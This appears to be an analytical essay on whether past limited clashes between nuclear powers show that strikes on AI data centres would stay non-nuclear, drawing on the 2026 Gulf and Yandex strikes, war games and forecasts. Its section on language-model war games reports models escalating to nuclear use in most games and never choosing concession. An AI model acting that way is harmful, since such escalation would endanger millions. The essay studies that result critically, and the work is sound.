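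The raid on militant camps that India considered in 2008 would have been much like the strikes it later launched, which stayed limited. In this case at least, the rejected strike doesn't look much more dangerous than the ones leaders chose, which gives some support to trusting the record. We can't say the same about the strikes considered in 1964 and 1969, because no nuclear-armed state has since openly bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme.

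### What a reason in a file is worth

Finding a warning about escalation in the papers on an abandoned strike doesn't show that the warning stopped it. Planners are supposed to list risks, so they will usually mention escalation whatever the leader's real reason. Suppose such a warning turns up in 90 per cent of cases where fear of escalation decided the matter, and in 60 per cent of cases where something else did. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability that fear decided it from 50 per cent to only

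$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.6.$$

A historian would learn more from cases in which officials dropped a plan when the risk of escalation rose, or revived it when the risk fell. The American interest in Soviet help is close to such a case. India did the opposite, becoming more willing to attack as Pakistan's arsenal grew.

### A larger set of attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled data on every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Their statistical analysis found that a state was more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if the two states had already fought each other, if the state building the programme was highly autocratic, or if the two governments had very different foreign policy interests.

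In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter states from attacking. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding counts against the idea that leaders simply avoid dangerous targets. In the earlier calculation, a leader attacks if the value of the strike, $B$, exceeds the expected loss, $pC$. The finding suggests that the hostility that makes a rival dangerous to attack also raises $B$, sometimes by enough to outweigh the danger.

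However, Fuhrmann and Kreps asked only about programmes in states that didn't yet have nuclear weapons, so their study should include no nuclear-armed targets. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in such countries. An attacker might have feared air raids, terrorism or the victim's allies, but not the victim's own nuclear weapons. The finding therefore can't show whether nuclear retaliation would deter a similar attack.

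The data also don't directly test how leaders choose between strikes, because a launched attack and a considered one both show only that a state was worried about the programme.

### Clashes that both sides hid

Some fights that stayed limited are missing from the usual list too. The main example in *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of covert conflict by the political scientist Austin Carson, is the two-year air war between Soviet and American pilots over Korea, which Arbitter (2020) describes in *Book Review*. The public learned of it only in the early 1990s, from the pilots and from Soviet archives. American officials knew at the time but, according to a separate review in Lawfare, kept the secret until the United States declassified a large set of intelligence documents about half a century later.

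Carson's explanation is that both governments feared escalation. If Americans had known that Soviet pilots were shooting down their airmen, many would have demanded revenge. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a discussion of the book by other scholars, adds that a covert intervention can signal to the other side that the intervening state means to keep it limited. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), similarly treats secrecy as a way to keep a war limited.

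Leaving out hidden clashes makes the record look more dangerous than it was. Adding the Korean air war to the usual list of five clashes lowers the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of nuclear use per clash from 45 to 39 per cent. Counting each air battle separately would lower it much further, but the battles weren't independent tests because all were fought under the same orders and secrecy. Any other hidden clashes almost certainly ended without nuclear use too, because nobody could hide a nuclear attack for long.

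If Carson is right, though, the fighting over Korea stayed limited partly because the public didn't know about it. That offers some reassurance to a government planning to sabotage a training run secretly, since the victim might prefer to call the damage a technical fault. It is much less relevant to a missile strike on a data centre, which people would photograph within minutes.

Hidden clashes and unfought strikes bias the record in opposite directions, but they don't cancel out, even roughly, because hidden clashes are evidence about the fights that states choose, not about the strikes that leaders decided against.

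### Options that nobody proposed and threats that nobody meant

Archives can preserve only the proposals that someone made. In September 1964 Helms, who then ran the CIA's covert operations, raised the question of action against China's nuclear sites, and White House staff told him "to keep his mouth shut". We know this because one of them mentioned it in a memo. An official who guessed the answer and said nothing would have left no record of the idea.

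In the earlier example of ten strikes, leaders launched five with a 1 per cent risk of nuclear use and rejected five with a 30 per cent risk. There could also be ten more with a 60 per cent risk, so dangerous that nobody ever suggested them. A historian with access to every document would find only the first ten, whose average risk is 15.5 per cent, but the average for all twenty is about 38 per cent. Even complete archives would leave out the worst options, along with many harmless ones that nobody had any reason to want. Think-tank writers now discuss strikes on data centres, but they won't have to give the order, so their discussion doesn't show that such strikes are among the safer options.

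Public threats can distort the evidence in the opposite way, by adding strikes that nobody intended to launch. If the Soviet Union was only bluffing in 1969, counting the episode as a strike its leaders decided against would exaggerate how often fear restrains governments. Iran threatened a data centre in the Gulf and didn't carry out the threat, which could also have been a bluff.

Bluffs are hard to tell from real plans, even at the time. In 1969, American officials speculated that the Soviet Union might attack China's nuclear sites, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2001). The State Department put the chance at "substantially less than fifty-fifty" and thought Davydov had probably just been curious. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, took the possibility more seriously. In late August, American intelligence had noticed that the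 Soviet air force in the Far East was no longer flying, which can mean that aircraft are being prepared for an attack. But a government that wanted to frighten China would also have had good reason to ground its aircraft.

Later accounts can also be misleading. In 2010 a Chinese magazine reported that Nixon had prepared to attack more than 130 Soviet cities and bases if Moscow struck China. Gerson checked this against the American archives and found that Nixon's officials had decided to stay neutral.

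## Whether a limit found in past clashes applies to AI facilities

Even with a complete list of the strikes that states launched, hid or abandoned, a planner would still have to judge which of them resemble an attack on a data centre.

The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that any single case belongs to many classes at once. An insurer can treat a 50-year-old roofer who smokes as a man of 50, a smoker or a roofer, and each class has a different death rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Insurers can do this because they have records of thousands of 50-year-old smokers. But no nuclear-armed state has ever openly bombed another's leading AI project, so the narrowest class for such a strike contains no cases, and any wider class ignores some feature that may matter.

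Until 2026 there was also little evidence of how governments respond when somebody attacks their data centres. Two wars have now provided some.

### Iranian drones in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that about a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google and other American technology companies as possible targets in the Gulf. Iran then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion campus for OpenAI and its partners, but did not attack it.

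The damage has lasted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* quotes Amazon's conclusion in September that it could not restore access to anything stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups. The Emirates are reportedly reviewing the Stargate plan, and in mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

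We can learn very little about nuclear limits from these attacks. The Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. Amazon is American, but the United States was already at war with Iran, and nobody expected Washington to use nuclear weapons over lost cloud capacity in another country. Like Galwan, these attacks are censored observations far below any plausible limit. The threat to Stargate would be more informative if we knew why Iran didn't carry it out. Iran may have feared the American response, or it may never have meant the threat.

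### Ukrainian drones in Russia

Russia was the first side to attack data centres in the war in Ukraine. On 23 September 2026 it damaged one in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Within about two weeks Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies. Russia's defence ministry said the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army.

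Ukraine replied by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes serious damage at three sites. Drones shut down the Sasovo site completely on 8 October, disabled part of the Kaluga site the next day, and took the Vladimir site offline on 11 October. By 18 October they had also hit a Sberbank data centre still under construction and one belonging to the social media company VK.

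When the drones hit, Yandex's data center in Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) noted at the time that the building is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant, so the plant could have been the target. Attacks on two more Yandex sites within days make that unlikely, and Kyiv has described the strikes as retaliation for Russian strikes.

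Ordinary Russians noticed the damage immediately. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports failures in payments, taxi bookings and court hearings. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not three in four days.

It is less clear how much the strikes hurt Russian AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expected a further setback, because the supercomputers use American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace. But Yandex later said that all three machines had survived undamaged and that it was moving them to new sites, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Yandex has an obvious reason to play down its losses, though it did admit in November that it had permanently lost 2.84 per cent of the customer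 data affected, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

Russia has responded with more conventional attacks. On 10 October it hit an internet provider's data centre in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv. Five days later Putin said of the Ukrainians, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) notes that he may have meant either side's strikes on data centres. On 3 November Russia launched its largest attack of the year on Ukraine's energy system, though The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) doesn't connect it with the data centres. The exchange was still going on in December, when *IN BRIEF*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, reported a strike on a data centre in Dnipro.

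On 23 November Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, also issued a nuclear warning, in an article on when Russia may use such weapons. *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, quotes him as saying that Russian policy allows a preventive nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the state's existence or causes unacceptable damage. He included massed conventional air attacks that might cause a technological disaster among the grounds for such a strike. The loss of a country's main data centres could perhaps count as such a disaster, but reports of the article don't mention data centres. According to OBOZ.UA's *"Сигнал" для Запада* (2026), Medvedev also said there was no "direct need" for a nuclear strike. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in the same report, thinks that years of Ukrainian attacks inside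 Russia haven't made nuclear use more likely.

### What the Russian case adds

We now know that an enemy can bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres, including the most powerful ones owned by its largest technology company, without provoking nuclear use. Nobody could have shown this in September 2026. But the case differs in several ways from a strike on a leading Chinese project.

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could have used one without fearing nuclear retaliation from Ukraine. This makes Russia's restraint more impressive than it would have been towards a nuclear-armed attacker. But Ukraine also can't destroy Russia's nuclear arsenal, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that the drones were the start of an attempt to disarm them. Chinese leaders might well fear this if American missiles were flying towards targets deep inside China.

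The war had also been going on for more than four years, so these strikes didn't start the fighting, whereas a peacetime strike on China would. Russia's defence ministry said it shot down 399 Ukrainian drones on the night of the Sasovo attack, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). Sasovo was a small part of that night's attacks, and Russia was already fighting about as hard as it could with conventional weapons.

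The Yandex machines are also a long way from the frontier. In June 2026 they ranked 101st, 134th and 161st in the world, on a list that leaves out many private AI clusters. Between them they have a few thousand chips of a type released in 2020. By comparison, a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Russian leaders may badly want Yandex to work, but they can't have believed that those three machines were about to win them a race for superintelligence.

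The case does suggest that even a long-standing limit may not last. A pro-war Russian blogger said that both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until Moscow attacked first. If he is right, an analyst in August could have cited more than four years of restraint as evidence of a shared limit that had ended by October.

Ukraine also hit back at the same kind of target. China's most obvious reply to an American strike would likewise be an attack on American data centres, and the United States would then have to decide whether to escalate. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. How far a strike could go therefore depends on the American escalation limit as well as China's.

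### The comparison with Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare the sabotage of AI projects with the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. In some ways this is a closer match than a raid on militants or a fight over a ridge, because Israel and the United States feared that a technology would change the balance of power and tried milder measures before harsher ones. The Stuxnet computer worm, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Assassinations of Iranian scientists followed. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites, and the United States then bombed three of the main nuclear facilities.

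Iran answered the American raid by giving notice and then firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began within about a day. This is evidence that a government can lose much of a prized programme and still choose a limited reply. It is weaker evidence about how China would reply, because Iran had just spent twelve days losing an air war and had little hope of winning a larger one.

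But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the episode couldn't have ended with Iran using one. That was also part of why Iran was attacked. The attackers wanted to act before it had a bomb, partly because they expected a nuclear-armed Iran to be much harder to attack. American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, when the country had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it tested a weapon in 2006, although its programme has grown far more dangerous. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so in this respect it is more like North Korea than Iran.

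Whether a clash counts as limited also depends on when we judge it. In July 2025 the strikes on Iran looked like evidence that such attacks can stay limited. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and Iranian drones were hitting data centres in countries that had not started the war.

### What the facility is worth to its owner

The features of these cases are easier to compare side by side.

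| Attack | Attacker has nuclear weapons | Target state has nuclear weapons | War already under way | Target vital to the state's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Gulf data centres, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ukraine on Russian data centres, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel and the United States on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| India on militant sites in Pakistan, 7 May 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
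| A strike on a leading Chinese AI project | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |

Each feature in the last row has appeared in some past attack that didn't lead to nuclear use, but the features haven't appeared together. Those attacks therefore don't show that a strike combining them would stay non-nuclear. Deliberate nuclear use requires both the weapons and a strong enough reason to use them. Iran lacked the weapons, though it may have had the reason. Russia and Pakistan had the weapons but could do without what they had lost.

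The stakes seem to matter more than the kind of building or the number of missiles. Suppose a government thinks that losing the race for superintelligence would be as bad as a nuclear war. If it accepts the strike, it expects a 20 per cent chance of losing the race. If it hits back hard enough to stop the attacker's project too, that chance falls to 10 per cent, but hitting back carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. The total risk is then about 15 per cent, so hitting back is safer. A government that had lost only a mountain ridge would have no such danger to reduce, so the same 5 per cent risk would be a strong reason not to hit back.

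One can object that a nuclear explosion doesn't rebuild a data centre. High stakes might therefore lead only to fierce conventional retaliation.

That is probably right about deliberate nuclear attacks, but in Schram's model a long conventional war leaves the most time for an accidental one. There may also be an exception if Chinese leaders believed that American superintelligence would soon be able to find and destroy their nuclear weapons. Those weapons would then lose value every month, and waiting would look more dangerous than it ever did over Kashmir.

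The stakes also depend on what the attacker does next. If the United States destroyed a Chinese project and continued its own, China would face the outcome that, on MAIM's reasoning, states will use force to prevent. If the United States paused its own project as well, China would have lost much less, but it would have to trust a government that had just bombed it to honor the pause.

Chinese leaders may not see AI this way at all, as CNAS suggests, and then the past clashes are a better guide. The planner can't be sure which kind of rival he faces. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing regards the facility as vital. If it does, the risk of nuclear use is 20 per cent, and if it doesn't, the risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is

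$$0.2\times0.20+0.8\times0.01=0.048,$$

or about 5 per cent. More than four fifths of that comes from the possibility that Beijing sees the facility as vital, and no past limited clash covers that case. A hundred more clashes like Balakot could bring the 1 per cent down to nothing and leave the overall risk at 4 per cent.

### Misjudging the other side's limit

Governments have often been wrong about what their rivals would tolerate. In October 1950 Zhou Enlai warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington took this for a bluff, and within two months Chinese troops were driving the Americans back. Long experience of an enemy doesn't necessarily help. Speaking about Ukrainian strikes on Russian warehouses in October 2026, Putin said that Russia probably should have anticipated them, "but we thought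 those things wouldn't occur to them".

Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel looked for such misjudgements between the United States and China in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), using Chinese-language sources and interviews with Chinese strategists. They found that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it started, and so expect leaders on both sides to avoid starting one. American experts worry more that a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident, but are more confident that a nuclear war could stay limited.

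Each belief is fairly reassuring alone, but Cunningham and Fravel conclude that together they could quickly push a war towards unlimited nuclear use. After a strike on its data centres, China might retaliate heavily with conventional missiles because it didn't expect the war to turn nuclear. American leaders might then consider a small nuclear attack because they thought China would respond in proportion.

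China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which gives an American planner some reason to think its limit is high. However, Chinese strategists have debated whether the promise would hold if conventional attacks threatened China's nuclear forces. *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong* (Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard, 2026) warns about misperceptions of when the major powers would use nuclear weapons first, and stresses that they approach nuclear use differently. Russia's restraint after Sasovo may therefore be a poor guide to China's, even if the two attacks were otherwise the same.

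Choosing between targets can make a misjudgement worse. A planner might consider ten possible strikes, each with a real escalation limit of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. His estimates are right on average but typically miss by about 10 points. If he picks the strike with the highest estimated limit, that estimate will on average be about 65, so he will think he has about 15 points more room than he does. The error grows as he compares more options. This selection effect arises in his own planning, even when his analysts are honest and under no pressure from their leaders.

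### Strikes that need repeating

Everything so far concerns a single strike, but one may not be enough. In a model of how quickly the United States and China add computing power, even extensive physical attacks delay AI development by roughly one to five years. Each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's, so a country can replace what it lost. It can also assign all its surviving computers to its leading project. A strike small enough to look restrained would presumably cause a shorter delay.

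If each strike carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear use, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of three strikes leads to it is

$$1-0.95^3\approx0.14.$$

The total depends heavily on how long each delay lasts. These figures are for a government that wants to hold its rival back for ten years.

| Delay from each strike | Strikes needed | Chance of nuclear use, at 5% per strike |
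|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 10% |
| 2 years | 5 | 23% |
| 1 year | 10 | 40% |

The risks may not be independent. If the rival's limit were fixed, three equally violent strikes would together carry only the 5 per cent risk of the first. But the target is likely to adapt, which would make later strikes more violent. Less than three weeks after the attack on Sasovo, a Russian ministry recommended underground data centres (Heins 2026, *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*), which an attacker would need heavier weapons to destroy. If the risk doubled with each strike, from 5 to 10 to 20 per cent, the total risk would be about 32 per cent.

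Companies can also spread their computing across countries. According to TechRadar, some Russian businesses have looked at moving their computing to Kazakhstan, and two industry sources said a few had already started. If Chinese companies did the same, a second strike might have to hit a country that was not involved in the conflict.

Supporters of strikes can answer that the first one might bring the rival to the negotiating table and make a second unnecessary. This is possible, but past attacks on nuclear programmes offer little support for it. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 didn't resolve the dispute either. Hürriyet Daily News cites a New York Times report from October 2026 that the American and Israeli armed forces had prepared plans for yet another campaign.

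### Few people in the building

People who think a strike could stay limited have a good point about casualties. A data centre needs very few staff for its size, and the attack on Sasovo injured nobody. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states build their AI data centres away from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians. If no one dies, the attacked government faces less public pressure for revenge and can more easily accept the loss.

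Deaths are a poor guide to the danger of nuclear war, though. India's bombs at Balakot seem to have hit almost nothing, and a nuclear scare still followed. Kargil killed at least hundreds of soldiers, but Bell and Macdonald judge it less dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which hostile fire killed one American. A government that valued a data centre for what it could build there wouldn't be much comforted if the staff escaped a strike.

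Many data centres also do ordinary work that people depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the Yandex sites handled both everyday cloud services and AI, which is why drones aimed at them stopped payments and email. A strike on a site that only trained AI models would not interrupt such services. The largest new sites need so much electricity that companies may build them far from cities anyway.

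But the state that owns the data centres decides where they go, and it has to weigh its citizens' safety against the project's survival. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business told the Kyiv Independent that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow. After the October attacks, the Russian ministry advised putting new ones underground and making existing ones harder to see from the air. A government that expects more strikes has little reason to put its most valuable computers where an enemy could destroy them without killing anyone.

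## What war games and expert forecasts add to the record

If no past case is similar enough to a strike on a Chinese data centre, researchers can try to produce other evidence. They can put people in an invented crisis, ask experts for probabilities, or have language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play the opposing leaders. These methods can produce hundreds or thousands of results, compared with five limited clashes. But the results depend on who designed the crisis, who answered the question and what text the models were trained on, so they have their own selection effects.

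### War games with human players

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour had taken over one of its regions. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

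The researchers also randomly gave the teams different intelligence. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a while. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. No team chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario, but 9 per cent did in the second.

| What the team's intelligence said | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
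|---|---|
| Only we have the cyber weapon | 21% |
| Both sides have it | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has it | 0% |
| Neither side has it | 0% |

Many scholars had feared that a government in danger of losing control of its nuclear weapons would rush to use them. In the game, most teams in that position became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. Every team that chose a nuclear attack had the cyber weapon, and Schneider and colleagues think having it made players overconfident. There can't have been more than about ten such teams, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without the cyber weapon is harder to attribute to chance.

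The cautious teams' choices still carried some risk. Some teams facing the neighbour's cyber weapon gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or automated the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the team's command system, even if the neighbour had not used nuclear weapons.

A game like this avoids strategic selection because the players have to deal with whatever crisis the researchers give them. We can therefore learn something from it about crises that real leaders would have avoided. But the designers still choose which crises to invent, and the players are whoever agrees to take part. About 71 per cent of the players in this game were American, and only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

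The larger number of games can also mislead. Applying the earlier formula to 115 teams without nuclear use in the first scenario gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 2.6 per cent, far below the 45 per cent from five clashes. That bound covers only how often teams like these would choose a nuclear attack in their single response to that scenario. The teams had no live opponent who could escalate in reply, and the games left out events such as a submarine captain losing contact with headquarters.

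Older games provide better evidence of how senior officials reason. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of games that American officials played during the Cold War. The players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. So some of their restraint did not come from the fear on which Menon's two-step logic depends.

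The preference for conventional weapons might well survive a strike on a Chinese data centre, since China could reply in kind. But the Cold War games rarely repeated a scenario from the same starting point, so they can't show how much any one reason mattered. Historians can also read only the records the government has released.

The usual objection to war games is that the players risk nothing, even if they choose a nuclear attack. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, says that games give players a strong bias towards action, which would make the results too alarming. But it is also easy to stay calm when no aircraft has been shot down and no public is demanding revenge, and players may want to look responsible in front of their colleagues. We don't know which effect is larger.

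Schneider and colleagues reply that three hours of discussion in assigned roles is more absorbing than a survey. That probably helps, but the players still don't fear for their families. The comparisons between teams are more trustworthy than the percentages, because all the teams were equally safe. The lack of real danger may have changed how many teams used nuclear weapons, but it doesn't easily explain why every team that used them had the cyber weapon.

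### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

The largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys.

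The experts' median was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent, while a sample of the American public gave 10 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked 169 forecasters, in a 2022 tournament, how likely nuclear weapons were to reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2050. The experts' median was 3.4 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1.8 per cent.

The 2024 question is only loosely related to whether a clash would stay limited. A single small nuclear weapon used on a battlefield would end the zero-event record, but it would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study of agreement between experts and skilled forecasters, is more relevant because it covers both nuclear use and the escalation that might follow.

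The median participant in the 2024 survey thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a catastrophe. Tripling each group's median forecast gives about 15 per cent for the experts and 3 per cent for the superforecasters. These figures cover the whole period up to 2045, not just the conflict itself, and "violent conflict" could mean much more than one night of missiles. Still, they suggest that neither group expected fighting between nuclear-armed states to be safe. Participants also spread the risk fairly evenly across several rivalries, including the one between the United States and China.

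The forecasters had read about the limited clashes, so such a forecast is not entirely new evidence. Williams and colleagues report that participants with lower estimates stressed how long deterrence had worked. An adviser who cites both the clashes and a low forecast may therefore be counting some of the same evidence twice.

Asking more people doesn't solve this. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ forecasts is only as precise as the average of

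$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 110 experts and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The experts may still know things that the list of clashes leaves out, such as how a country's launch procedures work. Someone who has already taken the clashes into account should move towards the forecast only to the extent that the forecasters have such extra knowledge or better judgement.

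It will also be hard to tell from events which group was right. The superforecasters gave a 99 per cent chance of reaching 2045 without a catastrophe and the experts gave 95 per cent, so reaching it without one would barely help us choose between them. In a 2005 survey, 79 security and non-proliferation experts gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but there was an 80 per cent chance of that even if the forecast was right.

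Survivorship bias can also affect which forecasters we trust, because scoring them on such questions can reward the wrong people. Suppose the true risk of nuclear use is 1 per cent a year. A decade will pass without nuclear use about 90 per cent of the time, and after such a decade an overconfident forecaster who always said 0.1 per cent will have a slightly better score than one who always said 1 per cent.

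Superforecasters earned their reputations on many other political questions, so this may not be why their estimates were low. But it does make their reputations weaker evidence about nuclear war than about next year's elections. The experts may have the opposite bias, since people who worry about nuclear war are presumably more likely to make a career of studying it. Very few of the participants came from East Asia, which matters if we want to know how China would react.

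### Crises played by language models

Language models can play far more crises than people can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead invented nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

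At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a rule that simulates accidents escalated a less severe choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

Payne set the probability of accidents in the games himself, at 5 to 15 per cent for each nuclear-level action. The games therefore don't show how often accidents happen in real nuclear crises, and their accidents aren't evidence that luck decides such crises.

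Some reports made the main result sound even more alarming. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". That figure is a share of games, not of decisions, and an average game lasted about 16 turns.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got a very different figure by asking eight models separate multiple-choice questions. No model chose nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Suppose a model did choose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each turn. In a game with 32 decisions, the chance of at least one nuclear attack would be

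$$1-0.98^{32}\approx0.48.$$

The length of the games could account for much of the difference, but not all of it. Payne's rules probably contributed too. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, whereas a real government would have to live in the country afterwards.

Payne suggests that survivorship bias may make the human taboo on nuclear use look stronger than it is. He could be right, but the behaviour of the language models in his study doesn't show how people would behave under similar pressure. This is Panda and Reddie's main criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They consider the study thoughtful and useful for understanding language models, but think it offers little evidence about wars between human leaders.

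They also describe a selection effect in the models' training text. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. To deter their enemies, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and they mostly keep their doubts private. A model trained on public writing would therefore have learned from too many threats and too few expressions of doubt. Its training text would also include nothing by anyone who had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

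Other simulations have produced less alarming results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of more detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and it tended to start when a side was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was in danger. Keay says his exercises with human players had similar results. But he had given the model insights from human exercises, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

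### Why more runs don't mean more cases

Repeating a simulation is useful because the result of a single run could be noise. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

But repetition only tells us more precisely what the model does. Suppose a model uses nuclear weapons in half of its games and human leaders in the same position would do so in 30 per cent. If we use the model to estimate what the humans would do, the typical error after $n$ games is

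$$\sqrt{0.2^2+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}.$$

The error is about 20.6 percentage points after 100 games and 20.0 after 10,000. The remaining 20 points come from the difference between the model and the people, so playing more games will not reduce them.

Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but these came from 151 scenarios written by two people, and only 76 of those were about escalation. They therefore calculated their results by scenario rather than treating each answer as a separate case. Using eight models instead of one helps somewhat, but models from different companies were trained on much of the same text.

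Small changes in the setup can also change the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. The models also chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when the decision-maker was North Korea, but in about 10 per cent when it was the United States. When the country was China, the answers sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, though this does not show that China would keep that promise.

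### Whether any of this applies to AI facilities

The war games, forecasts and simulations measure different things, so we can't average their percentages. In most of them, nuclear use becomes more likely as fighting worsens or defeat gets closer. Schneider's teams used nuclear weapons only after an invasion, and forecasters expected open conflict to raise the risk. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of the others. Jensen and colleagues found a weaker pattern. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake, and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option, made no significant difference for most models.

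This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent. Payne based his list of actions on the escalation ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965, and Jensen's scenarios draw on research into past crises. The models were trained on much of the same literature that the forecasters have read. If that literature is wrong about how leaders behave, all of them could be wrong in the same way.

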